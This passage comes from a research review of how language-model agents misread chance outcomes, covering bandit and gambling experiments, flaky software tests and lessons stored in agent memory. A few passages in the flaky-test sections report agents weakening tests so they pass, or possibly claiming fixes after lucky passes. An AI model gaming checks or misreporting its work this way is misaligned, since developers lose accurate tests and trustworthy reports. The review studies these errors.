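where a higher τ makes the choice more predictable. Their fits gave low learning rates and a τ almost at 5, the highest value they allowed. From this they conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

That explanation doesn't seem to fully account for how rarely the agents switch planets after a loss. A planet that gives a reward 25% of the time has a long-run value of about 0.25. Even if the other planet's value is 0, a τ of 5 gives the favoured planet a probability of only 78%, so the agent should leave it about one time in five. DeepSeek and Gemini left after 3% of losses. A tendency to repeat the previous choice, whatever its value, could explain the difference, and Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest adding one to future versions of the model.

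### Following the latest outcome

Models behave very differently when they can also see the payoff of the option they didn't choose. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people on four tasks of 100 rounds each. Participants saw the payoffs of both options after every choice.

In one task, each round randomly selected one of two options to give a reward, which was 6 for option A and 9 for option B. The last round therefore gave no information about the next, and B was better on average, by 4.5 to 3. People chose B 65% of the time. Two models each did the task in two versions, one as a continuing chat and one with the full history included in every prompt. They chose B 50 to 53% of the time in three of these four cases and 61% in the fourth. In the chat versions, both models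 always chose the option that had given the reward in the previous round.

Across the four tasks, 78 to 91% of the models' choices fit this rule, compared with 67% of people's. Another task offered a risky option that usually gave a reward of 1 but led to a loss of 10 in a tenth of rounds. The models mostly avoided this option in the round after a loss, but by the round after that, the loss had almost no effect on their choices.

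Nobody told the models that the payoffs were stable, so it was reasonable for them to give recent rounds some extra weight in case the rates had changed. But a memory of about one round is much too short. It is similar to the memory of fewer than two coin flips that Gupta and colleagues estimated for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Repeating the full history in each prompt helped in some tasks. When B's reward was never lower than A's, Gemini chose B 67% of the time in the chat version and 96% with the full history, and GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 59% to 77%. In the task with opposite payoffs, the full history helped Gemini somewhat and GPT-4o mini hardly at all. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

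### What training on bandits teaches

Chen and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on bandit tasks, using either imitation of worked UCB examples or reinforcement learning. On average, the trained agents performed about as well as standard algorithms, and their performance held up on tasks six times longer than those in training.

But the trained agents were also more likely than the original models to abandon the best option early. Averages can hide this, so researchers also count suffix failures, which *DORA Explorer* (2026) defines as runs where the agent never chooses the best option in the second half. Some agents that learned to imitate UCB outperformed it by using variants that could stop exploring an option after poor short-term rewards.

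An agent may have very little evidence when it decides to drop an option for good. In one prompt that Chen and colleagues print, one option had a single draw, with a reward of −0.249, while the leading option had averaged 1.015 over seven draws. Rewards in these tasks have a standard deviation of 1, so the gap of 1.26 has a standard error of about 1.07. Because the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, dropping the first option for good would be premature.

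Abandoning an option early can still be a reasonable strategy in a short task. Training runs lasted 50 rounds, and in most short runs an agent earns more if it checks options that look weak less often, though it occasionally misses the best one. Training for average reward can therefore favour early abandonment even if the agent has no false belief about the option.

### Hot, cold and due

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that paid three times the bet with a 30% chance. Every bet therefore lost 10% on average, regardless of earlier results. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose the amount. All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose the amount, in 5 to 72% of games compared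 with 0 to 3% when the bet was fixed.

Claude 3.5 Haiku referred to streaks most clearly. In two of the replies Lee and colleagues print, it wrote that three or four losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak", even though both prompts stated the 30% win rate. In another game, after two $5 bets had won and two $10 bets had lost, the model inferred that smaller bets might help.

To measure how common such language was, Lee and colleagues searched the models' replies for fixed expressions. One group, which they called pattern belief, included "pattern", "trend", and any use of "machine" closely followed by "hot", "cold" or "due". Another group, for misjudged probabilities, included "overdue" and "bound to win".

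This comparison excludes games whose prompt hinted at a hidden pattern. In the remaining games, four models used pattern language more often when they could choose their bets, by 0.8 to 7.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B used it less often, by 2.3 and 6.0 points. The results for misjudged probabilities were also mixed.

These counts are weak evidence of false beliefs. Lee and colleagues did not validate the search rules against human judgement, and a search for "pattern" also matches replies that deny there is a pattern. They report differences only for the whole group of expressions, so the results don't show how often each model called the machine hot, cold or due.

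The models changed their bets after wins and losses. When they could choose the amount, the share of their balance they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Both figures overstate the reaction because Lee and colleagues counted any fall in the share as zero. Even a model that picked its bets at random would therefore show a rise. A loss also shrinks the balance, so the same bet becomes a larger share of it. With fixed $10 bets, the share rose by 10% after a loss for this reason alone.

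The language comparison was between games with and without a choice of bet, so it can't be used to determine whether models bet more just after writing about a cold streak. Talk of winning back losses rose more consistently, in five of the six models. Some of the larger bets may have been attempts to recover a loss, without any belief that the odds had changed.

### Beliefs that barely move

Some agents seem to make the opposite error and learn too little from what they see. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person and rate the machine's risk after each round. In the poor role, it played an average of 37 rounds per session, and the correlation between its risk rating and the round number was only 0.03. Dubedy concludes that the model's beliefs barely changed with experience.

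The correlation is a poor test of this, because ratings that rose after losses and fell after wins could also show no overall trend. The fairness ratings are more informative. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 60 out of 100 to a machine that paid out half the time and 54 to one that paid out 35% of the time. The difference is small, but GPT-4.1 had limited evidence. After 37 rounds on the second machine, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a fair machine would be hard to rule out, and GPT-4.1's usual verdict of "uncertain" was defensible.

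On a third machine, the chance of a win started at 40% and rose by 5 points with each loss in a row, up to 80%. A player who thought a win was "due" after a losing streak would have been right. GPT-4.1 rated this machine almost the same as the 35% one. In the middle-income role, it also bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses, even though a win was more likely after losses.

Reversal-learning tasks, in which the better option becomes the worse one without notice, give stronger evidence that models can underreact. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had agents choose between two planets. In one state, the first planet gave a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%. Another state swapped these rates, and in a third both planets gave a reward 50% of the time. The state changed once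 the agent had made the target choice in at least seven of its last ten trials, or after 16 trials if it had not. The prompt included a warning that the better planet could change several times and that even the better planet sometimes loses.

Each model completed 200 runs of 250 trials in which the states followed a fixed cycle, and another 200 runs in which the next state was random. The table shows the fixed-cycle results next to reference data from people.

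| | Switched after a loss | Trials on the old option after a reversal | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 19.6 | 84 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

In every state, the two planets' chances of a win add up to 100%, so an agent that chose by coin flip would expect 125 wins. DeepSeek won far fewer than that, and the other two won about that many. With random states, all three won more often (118, 136 and 131 wins), although they stayed with the old option even longer. The old state can return at any time in this condition, so an agent that never switched is sometimes right again.

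Rarely switching after a loss can be reasonable. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its planet is the one that pays off 80% of the time rather than the one that pays off 20% of the time. One loss lowers its confidence to 69%, and a second in a row lowers it to 36%. It should therefore stay after one loss and switch after two, like the agent with the failing tool in the first section. If the rates reverse while it is on the better planet, this rule keeps it there for 2.8 trials on average, close to the figure for people. Gemini and GPT-5.2 took more than twice as long to switch, and DeepSeek took about seven times as long.

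Models can adapt to changing rules when feedback contains no noise. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* describes a card-sorting task in which the hidden rule changes without notice but every "correct" or "incorrect" is accurate. In that 2025 study, all the models except DeepSeek did significantly better than people.

### False belief, too little exploration or repetition?

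An agent that settles early on the worse option may believe that option is better because it has seen too few draws. It may also have no firm belief and fail to check the alternative, or it may be continuing the text in its context, where the same choice appears repeatedly. Only the first explanation involves mistaking noise for structure. All three can produce the same choices, so we can't distinguish them by total reward.

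Too little exploration can't explain the models' choices in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment, because the models saw both payoffs whichever option they chose. Simple repetition can't explain them either, because in the task with opposite payoffs the chat versions kept switching to the option that had just won. The models gave far too much weight to the latest outcome. This looks like a false belief about the options, although a model could behave the same way by picking whichever option had the larger number in the last message.

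In the delegation study, by contrast, the prompt gave correct totals and no list of past choices, so the agent had no sequence to continue and no need to count. It still committed early, which suggests that it explored too little or trusted small samples too much. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) adds some evidence that models explore too little. Older models often committed early to a worse option when told to choose the best one, and explored better when told to find out which was best.

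Repetition most likely explains why DeepSeek almost never switched after a loss in either planet experiment. Those experiments allowed only a one-letter answer, so the model could not write out its reasoning. Predicting an agent's choices well would not show why it makes them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that a simple model of repetition predicted choices in a reversal task reasonably well. Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs not at all.

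The most direct approach is to ask for the agent's conclusion separately from its choices. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The agent pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without reward and then had to name the one that differed from the rest. In some rounds the researchers blocked up to three buttons, so an agent that kept repeating its last choice sometimes had to pick another.

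Guiomar and colleagues then calculated how often each agent would have been right if it had drawn the best possible conclusion from its own evidence. This let them separate losses due to poor conclusions from losses due to poor choices of what to press. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor choices by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at gathering evidence.

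Agents can gather evidence poorly by exploring without enough focus, as well as by exploring too little. In this task, the best strategy is to keep pressing the available button that seems most likely to be the odd one. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of what it had seen.

A harness can also supply the exploration strategy and leave the model smaller tasks. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) had one model record what was known and uncertain, a second propose a plausible hypothesis, and a third act as if that hypothesis were true. Because the hypothesis varies while evidence is limited, the agent explores without deciding to. This worked considerably better than other agent designs in tasks that required careful exploration. In one environment with random transitions, though, it worked well only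 after the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the stronger o1-mini.

A cleaner test of early commitment would show the agent a history of rewards from choices the experimenter had made, then ask it to estimate each option's reward rate before choosing. If its estimates were right but it still never tried an uncertain option, the problem would be too little exploration. If its estimates changed when past draws from fixed rates were only reordered, it would be reading meaning into their order. If reordering left its estimates unchanged but it chose whichever option the experimenter had picked most recently, it would be copying.

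## What do coding agents make of a test or tool that fails at random?

Unlike a bandit task, which is openly random, a software test should give the same result every time it runs on the same code. When a test fails, a coding agent therefore has good reason to look for a cause in the program, especially in its own last edit. If the test is flaky, the agent can end up changing code that wasn't broken.

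### Why tests fail at random

Timing is a common cause of random test failures. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs flaky tests at Uber. In one example, a test checks whether a program calls a certain function. The program makes the call in a separate thread, and the test doesn't wait for that thread. On a busy machine, the test sometimes finishes before the call happens, so it fails.

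Of the 197 repairs that Uber's developers accepted, 37% fixed scheduling problems like this one. Another 33% fixed tests that passed only if the items in an unordered collection happened to come out in the expected order. Clock readings caused the failures in 19%, for instance when two readings fell on either side of a second. In 8%, tests interfered with each other through shared state, such as a setting that several parallel tests overwrite. A few others involved random inputs, some of them invalid. Network and file access can also cause random failures, for instance when a service is slow or a file is left over from an earlier run. These shares describe faults that the system could repair in one company's Go code, so they may not hold for flaky tests in general.

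### How much does one pass prove?

Suppose a test fails 20% of the time regardless of the code. An agent sees it fail, edits an irrelevant line, runs it again and sees it pass. The edit appears to have fixed the test, which had an 80% chance of passing anyway. If the agent was 50% sure beforehand that its edit was a real fix, and a real fix would make the test always pass, then seeing it pass should raise the agent's confidence only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%.

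If a test fails at random 20% of the time and the agent's edit fixes nothing, the test will still pass n times in a row with probability 0.8^n. That is 5.5% for 13 passes and 4.4% for 14, so the agent needs 14 passes to bring the probability below 5%. How confident it can then be in the fix depends on how confident it was before the runs. If it started at 50%, 14 passes raise its confidence to 96%. But if only one such edit in ten is a real fix, 14 passes raise the probability that this one is to 72%, and the agent needs 24 passes to reach 95%.

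Rerunning the test first usually takes much less effort than editing right away. A lasting bug will make the test fail again, but this test passes on 80% of reruns, and two reruns both fail only 4% of the time. The table gives the fewest runs needed to bring the chance of being misled below 5%.

| How often the test fails by chance | Reruns before the edit, to see a pass | Passes in a row after the edit |
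|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 2 | 14 |
| 10% | 2 | 29 |
| 1% | 1 | 299 |

The calculation assumes that runs are independent. If a leftover file causes the failure, every rerun in the same directory may fail too. A pass on unchanged code also doesn't rule out a real timing bug in the program.

Coding agents have many chances to encounter a random failure. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) reports an average of 8.8 test executions per task in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench. At Google, flaky failures broke 3.5% of automated test pipeline runs, according to a figure cited in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026). If each test execution by an agent carried the same risk, about a quarter of tasks would include at least one random failure. The true share is probably lower, because a pipeline run usually covers far more tests than an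 agent runs at once.

### Do agents blame or credit their own edits?

We found no study that directly measures how often agents blame their own edit for a random failure, or credit it for a random pass. We infer that they do, partly from the calculation above and partly from results on other tasks. For example, GPT-5.2 gave high ratings for a connection between events that merely followed one another.

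*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a test with random results can push successive revisions further from correct behaviour. It advises deciding, before each new attempt, whether the fault lies in the program, the environment or the test. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly recommends that a review agent combine several runs or check for flakiness before treating a result as evidence. Both describe what could go wrong but do not measure how often it does.

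Agents sometimes rerun tests on unchanged code, though not necessarily to check whether a result was due to chance. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same test eight times in nine steps, filtering the output differently each time to diagnose two errors. Reruns like these would expose a flaky test only if the agent compared the results.

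The harness can handle some random failures for the agent. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which Google uses to repair tests that fail on a developer's change before the change is merged. FlowAgent skips tests already known to be flaky. For the rest, its prompt asks the model for the modifications "required to fix the failing tests", which implies that something needs fixing, much as the number-series question implied that there was a rule. Before showing a fix to the developer, FlowAgent checks that the agent ran the tests in its last round, or runs them again. If one passing run is enough, a useless fix for a flaky test that isn't yet known to be flaky and fails 20% of the time would get through 80% of the time.

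Three experienced developers judged FlowAgent's fixes correct for 131 of 195 failures, or 67%. The other 64 include wrong fixes of every kind, so the figure doesn't show how many of them had passed by luck.

### Do agents write flakier tests than people?

Agents also write tests, so they can add noise to their own feedback. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) searched 179,732 test files from agents' code contributions and 24,941 from people's for patterns that often make tests flaky, such as fixed waiting times, random values, clock readings and file access. The "candidate rate" was 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for people, mainly because agents used more random or time-dependent values and more file access.

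This figure appears to be the average number of suspicious patterns per file. It is not a rate of flaky tests, and many uses of those patterns are harmless. The paper describes a second stage, in which the researchers would run 1,000 candidates from each group 100 times, but it reports no confirmed share of flaky tests, and its introduction says that they did not run the tests. The two sets of files may also differ in kind, since the search program recognised assertions (statements that check a result) in 16% of the agents' files and only 7% of the people's.

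Berndt and colleagues had two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, extend the test suites of four database systems, then ran each test 30 times. In SAP HANA, 0.3 to 0.4% of the new tests were flaky, compared with 0.07% of the existing ones. In MySQL, 0.2% of one model's tests and 0.7% of the other's were flaky, compared with 0.6% of the existing ones. None of the existing tests for SQLite and DuckDB were flaky, but 99 of the roughly 384,000 tests the models wrote for them were.

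The two models together produced only 16 flaky tests for the first two systems. The comparison also favours the existing tests, because developers have had years to fix the flaky ones. New tests written by people would be a fairer comparison. Thirty runs also miss many tests that rarely fail. A test that fails with probability p fails at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so 30 runs catch 99% of tests that fail 15% of the time, but only 26% of tests that fail 1% of the time.

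Of the models' flaky tests, 63% relied on an order that the database doesn't guarantee. Both models also wrote a test that fills a table with 10,000 random numbers and requires a measure of their spread to equal exactly 250. The measure should come out near 250 but will vary from run to run.

Flakiness can also spread from old tests to new ones. Berndt and colleagues added an assertion that randomly fails half the time to the existing tests, then showed those tests to the models. The models copied the assertion into about two thirds of their new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL.

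An experimenter could measure false credit directly by hiding the same coin flip in a test that an agent has to repair. The experimenter would then count how often the agent edits the program after a random failure and how often it claims to have fixed the problem after a random pass.

### Can a model recognise a flaky test by reading it?

Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, asked three models to judge from a test's code whether the test was flaky. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The best scores were 0.27 on one collection of tests and 0.17 on the other.

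In the second collection, FlakeBench, only 3% of the tests are flaky. The best model found 53% of these, but nine in ten of the tests it called flaky were not. Asking for step-by-step reasoning about possible problems made this worse. Qwen3-Coder then found 95% of the flaky tests, up from 57%, but it called most of the collection flaky, and only 4% of its warnings were right. Almost any test contains something that could go wrong, so a model that searches for a source of flakiness will usually find one. Even at temperature zero, up to a quarter of GPT-4o's answers changed when the researchers repeated the experiment.

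People might not do much better with the same information. Two reviewers looked at 50 flaky tests and often judged that a competent developer would not recognise the problem from the test code. One test failed because a helper function, which the test code didn't show, changed a counter.

Specialised classifiers that once seemed to have solved the problem of detecting flaky tests can fail on unfamiliar projects. For *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) trained two such classifiers on 54,468 tests from 57 projects. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flaky tests found with the share of warnings that are right, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The better classifier scored 0.75 when its training data included other tests from the same projects. On projects absent from its training data, it scored 0.035, lower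 than the 0.054 from calling every test flaky. The same classifiers found 261 of 263 flaky tests in FlakeBench, probably because FlakeBench includes only types of flakiness that tend to be visible in the code.

An agent can read the log as well as the test code, but this may not be enough either. One of the researchers searched both for the causes of 86 flaky tests of complete applications, and found the cause in 42% of cases. Gültekin and colleagues conclude that the useful question is whether a particular failure was random, and that answering it takes evidence from running the test.

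### What reruns add to a repair

FlakyGuard, the system at Uber, first runs the suspect test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, and stops if it can't. It then records which functions the program called in a failing run, and a model picks out the relevant ones, names a cause and writes a fix. FlakyGuard then runs the changed test another 1,000 times and discards the fix if any run fails. It allows up to 18 attempts per test.

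Over six months, FlakyGuard reproduced 798 of 1,115 reported failures and produced fixes for 380 of them. Developers accepted 197 of those fixes. In a separate comparison of two models, Li and colleagues examined 19 tests where both models had seen the same code but only one repaired the test. In seven of these, the unsuccessful model named a plausible but wrong cause, and its fix failed the reruns. This is the closest evidence we have of models inventing a cause for a random failure, although the tests were already known to be flaky and the models were explaining why.

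A thousand clean runs are strong evidence that a fix helped if the test originally failed 1% of the time, because a useless fix would pass them all only about once in 23,000 tries. They are weak evidence if the test originally failed once in 1,000 runs, because a useless fix would then pass 37% of the time. If an agent tried 18 useless fixes, at least one would almost certainly pass.

Reruns also can't detect a fix that removes the failure by weakening the test. For the test that didn't wait for its thread, an easy fix is to stop requiring the function call. The test then passes every time but no longer checks what it was written to check. Developers told the researchers they did not want such fixes.

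Gültekin and colleagues cite a report from SAP that rerunning flaky failures on one product's main branch takes 500 hours of computing a day.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Some agents repeat a failed call unchanged instead of inventing a cause for the failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It took a tool call that would fail at a given point in a task, for example because it lacked a required argument, and compared the model's probability of writing that call before and after the call and its error message were added to the context. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always picked the most likely next token, they wrote that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

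To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. The acknowledgement alone produced 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying text from their context, and the error message did little to prevent this.

He also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks under different harnesses.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
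|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Deletes the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| Keeps everything but blocks the exact call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure did worst because it restored the context that had produced the call, and a model that always picks the most likely token then writes the same call again. With 24 tasks, a difference of 8 percentage points in the solve rate is only two tasks. Repetition weakened with model size in SmolLM2, the only family Gumaan tested at more than one size, and Llama-3.2-1B never copied the failed call exactly. The result may therefore not apply to the far larger models in current coding agents.

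All these calls failed for lasting reasons. After a timeout, repeating the call would have been sensible, and a harness that blocks repeats of failed calls would prevent that. The repeats suggest that the model missed a signal, but they don't show that it judged the failures to be bad luck.

An agent would also struggle to work out from experience when retrying helps. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, restarted three GPT-5.6 models from 12 failed tasks and had them retry, verify the result or hand over to another agent. With one trial of each option, two independent comparisons agreed 85% of the time for one model, but only because every trial had failed and the options tied. Reliably telling apart options whose success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points would take hundreds or thousands of trials of each.

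### Training with unreliable tools

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents more robust by using reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, in unreliable environments. In up to half of the practice attempts at each task, another model added errors, false information or clutter to the tools' replies, removed parts of them, or made the simulated user vague or inconsistent. The training compared noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, so that an attempt did not count as poor just because its tools had failed. It increased the noise once the current level lowered the success rate by less than 5 percentage points.

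Compared with the same training without noise, this raised success by 1 to 7 points on a noisy benchmark across six kinds of task, and by 0.5 to 3 points on ordinary benchmarks. Any single gain that small could be chance, though all twelve comparisons showed a gain.

The amount of noise in training made a large difference. On food-delivery tasks with disturbed tools, the smaller model succeeded 16% of the time after training without noise, 21.5% after the mixed training, and 13% when every practice attempt was noisy. In that last case, its success with reliable tools also fell, from 21% to 15%. A plausible reason is that rewards are a poorer guide to which actions worked when noise affects every attempt.

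On retail tasks with disturbed tools, the mixed training also cut the smaller model's tool calls from 13.9 to 11.4 per task, while training without noise left them almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to fewer redundant calls. They measured task success rather than the agents' explanations of failures, so the agents may have become better at working around bad replies but not at telling random faults from lasting ones.

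## Do chance outcomes become lasting rules in an agent's memory?

When a coding agent misreads a flaky test, the mistake usually harms only the current task, because the agent's context disappears when the task ends. But many agents now also have a memory that carries over to later tasks. After a run, a language model writes a short lesson to guide later runs, and the harness adds it to the agent's context when it may be useful. If the model draws a wrong conclusion from a chance failure, every later run that reads the lesson can repeat the mistake.

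### How agents write lessons and read them back

Reflexion, a 2023 design, has the agent criticise its own attempt after each failure and adds the critique to the context of the next attempt. The model's weights stay the same, so everything the agent learns is in the text. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports that Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection.

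ExpeL shares lessons across tasks by having a model compare a list of general rules with past runs and add, edit or remove rules. ReasoningBank extracts up to three pieces of advice from each run and later retrieves those that best match a new task. It uses different instructions for writing advice from successful and failed runs.

The model that writes the lesson often can't know why a run succeeded or failed. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that a run comes with a single label, success or failure, which doesn't show which of its many actions mattered. The model has to write a lesson even when chance decided the outcome and none of the actions mattered.

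### Why a stored error can outlast the evidence against it

An agent that avoids a tool because of a lesson gets no new results from that tool, just as a bandit player learns nothing more about an option it has dropped. The agent usually sees the lesson but not the run it came from, so it can't check whether the run supports the lesson.

An agent may not correct the error even when it can see the evidence against it. Dixit and colleagues examined old logs of Reflexion agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agents wrote reflections in 50 tasks. In 16 of these, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 reflections mentioned the object the task was about. One agent was told at the start of every attempt to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but it wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and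 a microwave.

The count of 121 is a crude measure of false beliefs, since a reflection can omit the object's name and still be right about what went wrong. Deleting the memory is a better test. Without it, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, when they had previously taken seven and eight attempts. It still did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so false notes can't have been the only obstacle. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a very old model. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time, though it repeated itself about as much.

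There is some evidence of the same problem in a newer model. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Every hour the agents lost their context and kept only the files they had written. One agent wrongly wrote in its memory file that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers in five one-hour tests. The belief may have begun with a few unlucky placements or with poor technique.

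Another agent on the island had recorded as fact that it couldn't place a certain rock. It later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and abandoned the belief. An agent is less likely to correct a lesson this way if the lesson discourages it from trying again.

Agents can also correct one error and keep another in the same update. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory wrongly recorded that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot in that update and several more, even though it kept seeing an empty pot.

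Trusting only lessons that many runs have produced would filter out some chance errors, because independent runs rarely make the same mistake by chance. It doesn't help when the runs share a wrong assumption. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a popular lesson that an agent reading a long list page by page should continue until a page holds fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the software returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without memory.

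### Judging a decision by its outcome

Outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey described in people in 1988, is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. An agent that picks the more reliable of two tools has chosen well even if the tool then fails by chance. If the agent concludes from the failure that it chose badly, it shows outcome bias.

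ReasoningBank seems to encourage this error with its failure instruction, which has the model think about why the run failed and then write down strategies that would prevent the failure. The released version also favors concrete recovery procedures. The instruction doesn't allow for the answer that the decision was sound and the agent was unlucky, much as the number-series prompt didn't allow for "random". Nakayashiki cites a study in which agents whose instructions presupposed failures built guards against failures that had never happened.

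### A lesson written from bad luck

Nakayashiki's own experiment, *Lessons from Luck*, is the most direct test of whether chance outcomes affect an agent's next decision through such lessons. He built 256 cases, called worlds. Each gives an agent a recurring job, such as sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the worse one 50 to 70%. The gap is wide enough that one more result can't change which tool is better.

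Each world came with scripted versions of a previous run. The scripted agent read the log and used either the better or the worse tool, and Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, a success or a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from the run, using ReasoningBank's released instructions with two small changes. A fresh session of the same model (the reader) saw the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, then chose the tool to call first in the next run.

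The memory item was either the lesson from the reported run or a lesson from the same choice of tool with the opposite outcome. As controls, other readers got either a true but irrelevant note or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki tested 11 models, which gave 90,084 valid answers. He published and timestamped the analysis plan before the main run. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool, averaged over the models.

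| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant note | Order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

After a chance failure of the better tool, readers chose the worse one 11.6% of the time if they had the lesson from that failure, and 0.4% of the time if they had the irrelevant note. Some readers might switch just because they have seen a failure, whatever is in memory. To separate the two influences, Nakayashiki uses a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the effect of the failure report alone:

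(failure with lesson − success with lesson) − (failure with note − success with note)

= (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation. The second bracket is only 0.3 points, so the failure report had almost no effect without the lesson. The lesson also had almost no effect without the failure report. Readers who saw the same lesson after the better tool succeeded chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

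The lesson therefore didn't work as a permanent rule against the better tool. It mattered only right after a failure, which limits the harm. When the tools succeed 87.5% and 60.4% of the time, switching away from the better one lowers the chance of success by 27 points. If 11.2% of readers switch because of the lesson, the average success rate of the next run falls by about 3 points. If the lesson stayed in memory and had the same effect after every later failure, the agent would make an extra switch in about 1.4% of runs, because the better tool fails once in eight runs. The harm could be greater in a memory that gains a new lesson after every failure, but the experiment tested only one lesson, which the reader used once.

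### Why good luck had so little effect

Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no measurable effect. The same calculation gives (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to an exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

Nakayashiki suggests that the two writing instructions may explain the difference, since only the failure instruction calls for a change. The log may also have kept readers from being misled by good luck, because it plainly showed which tool was worse. An agent without such a log might well copy a lucky success. The comparison also isn't purely between good and bad luck, because the scripted agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

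### How the lessons misled their readers

In one world, the better backup tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the other in 196. After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if the first tool fails, an agent should immediately try the other in the same run. That advice is sensible during a run, but the reader applied it at the start of the next one and chose the worse tool, even though the log included a statement that failures were independent.

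Grok 4.7 made a more basic mistake in one lesson, describing the historical success rate as "a weak tie-break, not a health check", and the lesson's reader also switched tools. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one world that a single failure was "expected variance" and that the agent should keep using the more reliable tool.

Grok drew too strong a lesson from one failure, while Qwen's reader misapplied a reasonable lesson. Nakayashiki did not measure how often each problem occurred. The 11.6% figure is therefore not the rate at which models invent a cause for a random failure, and that rate may be considerably lower.

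In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the others. As the first section explained, switching is a clear error only in the worlds with that statement. But readers with the irrelevant note almost never switched in either half, so they evidently didn't treat one failure as a good enough reason to switch.

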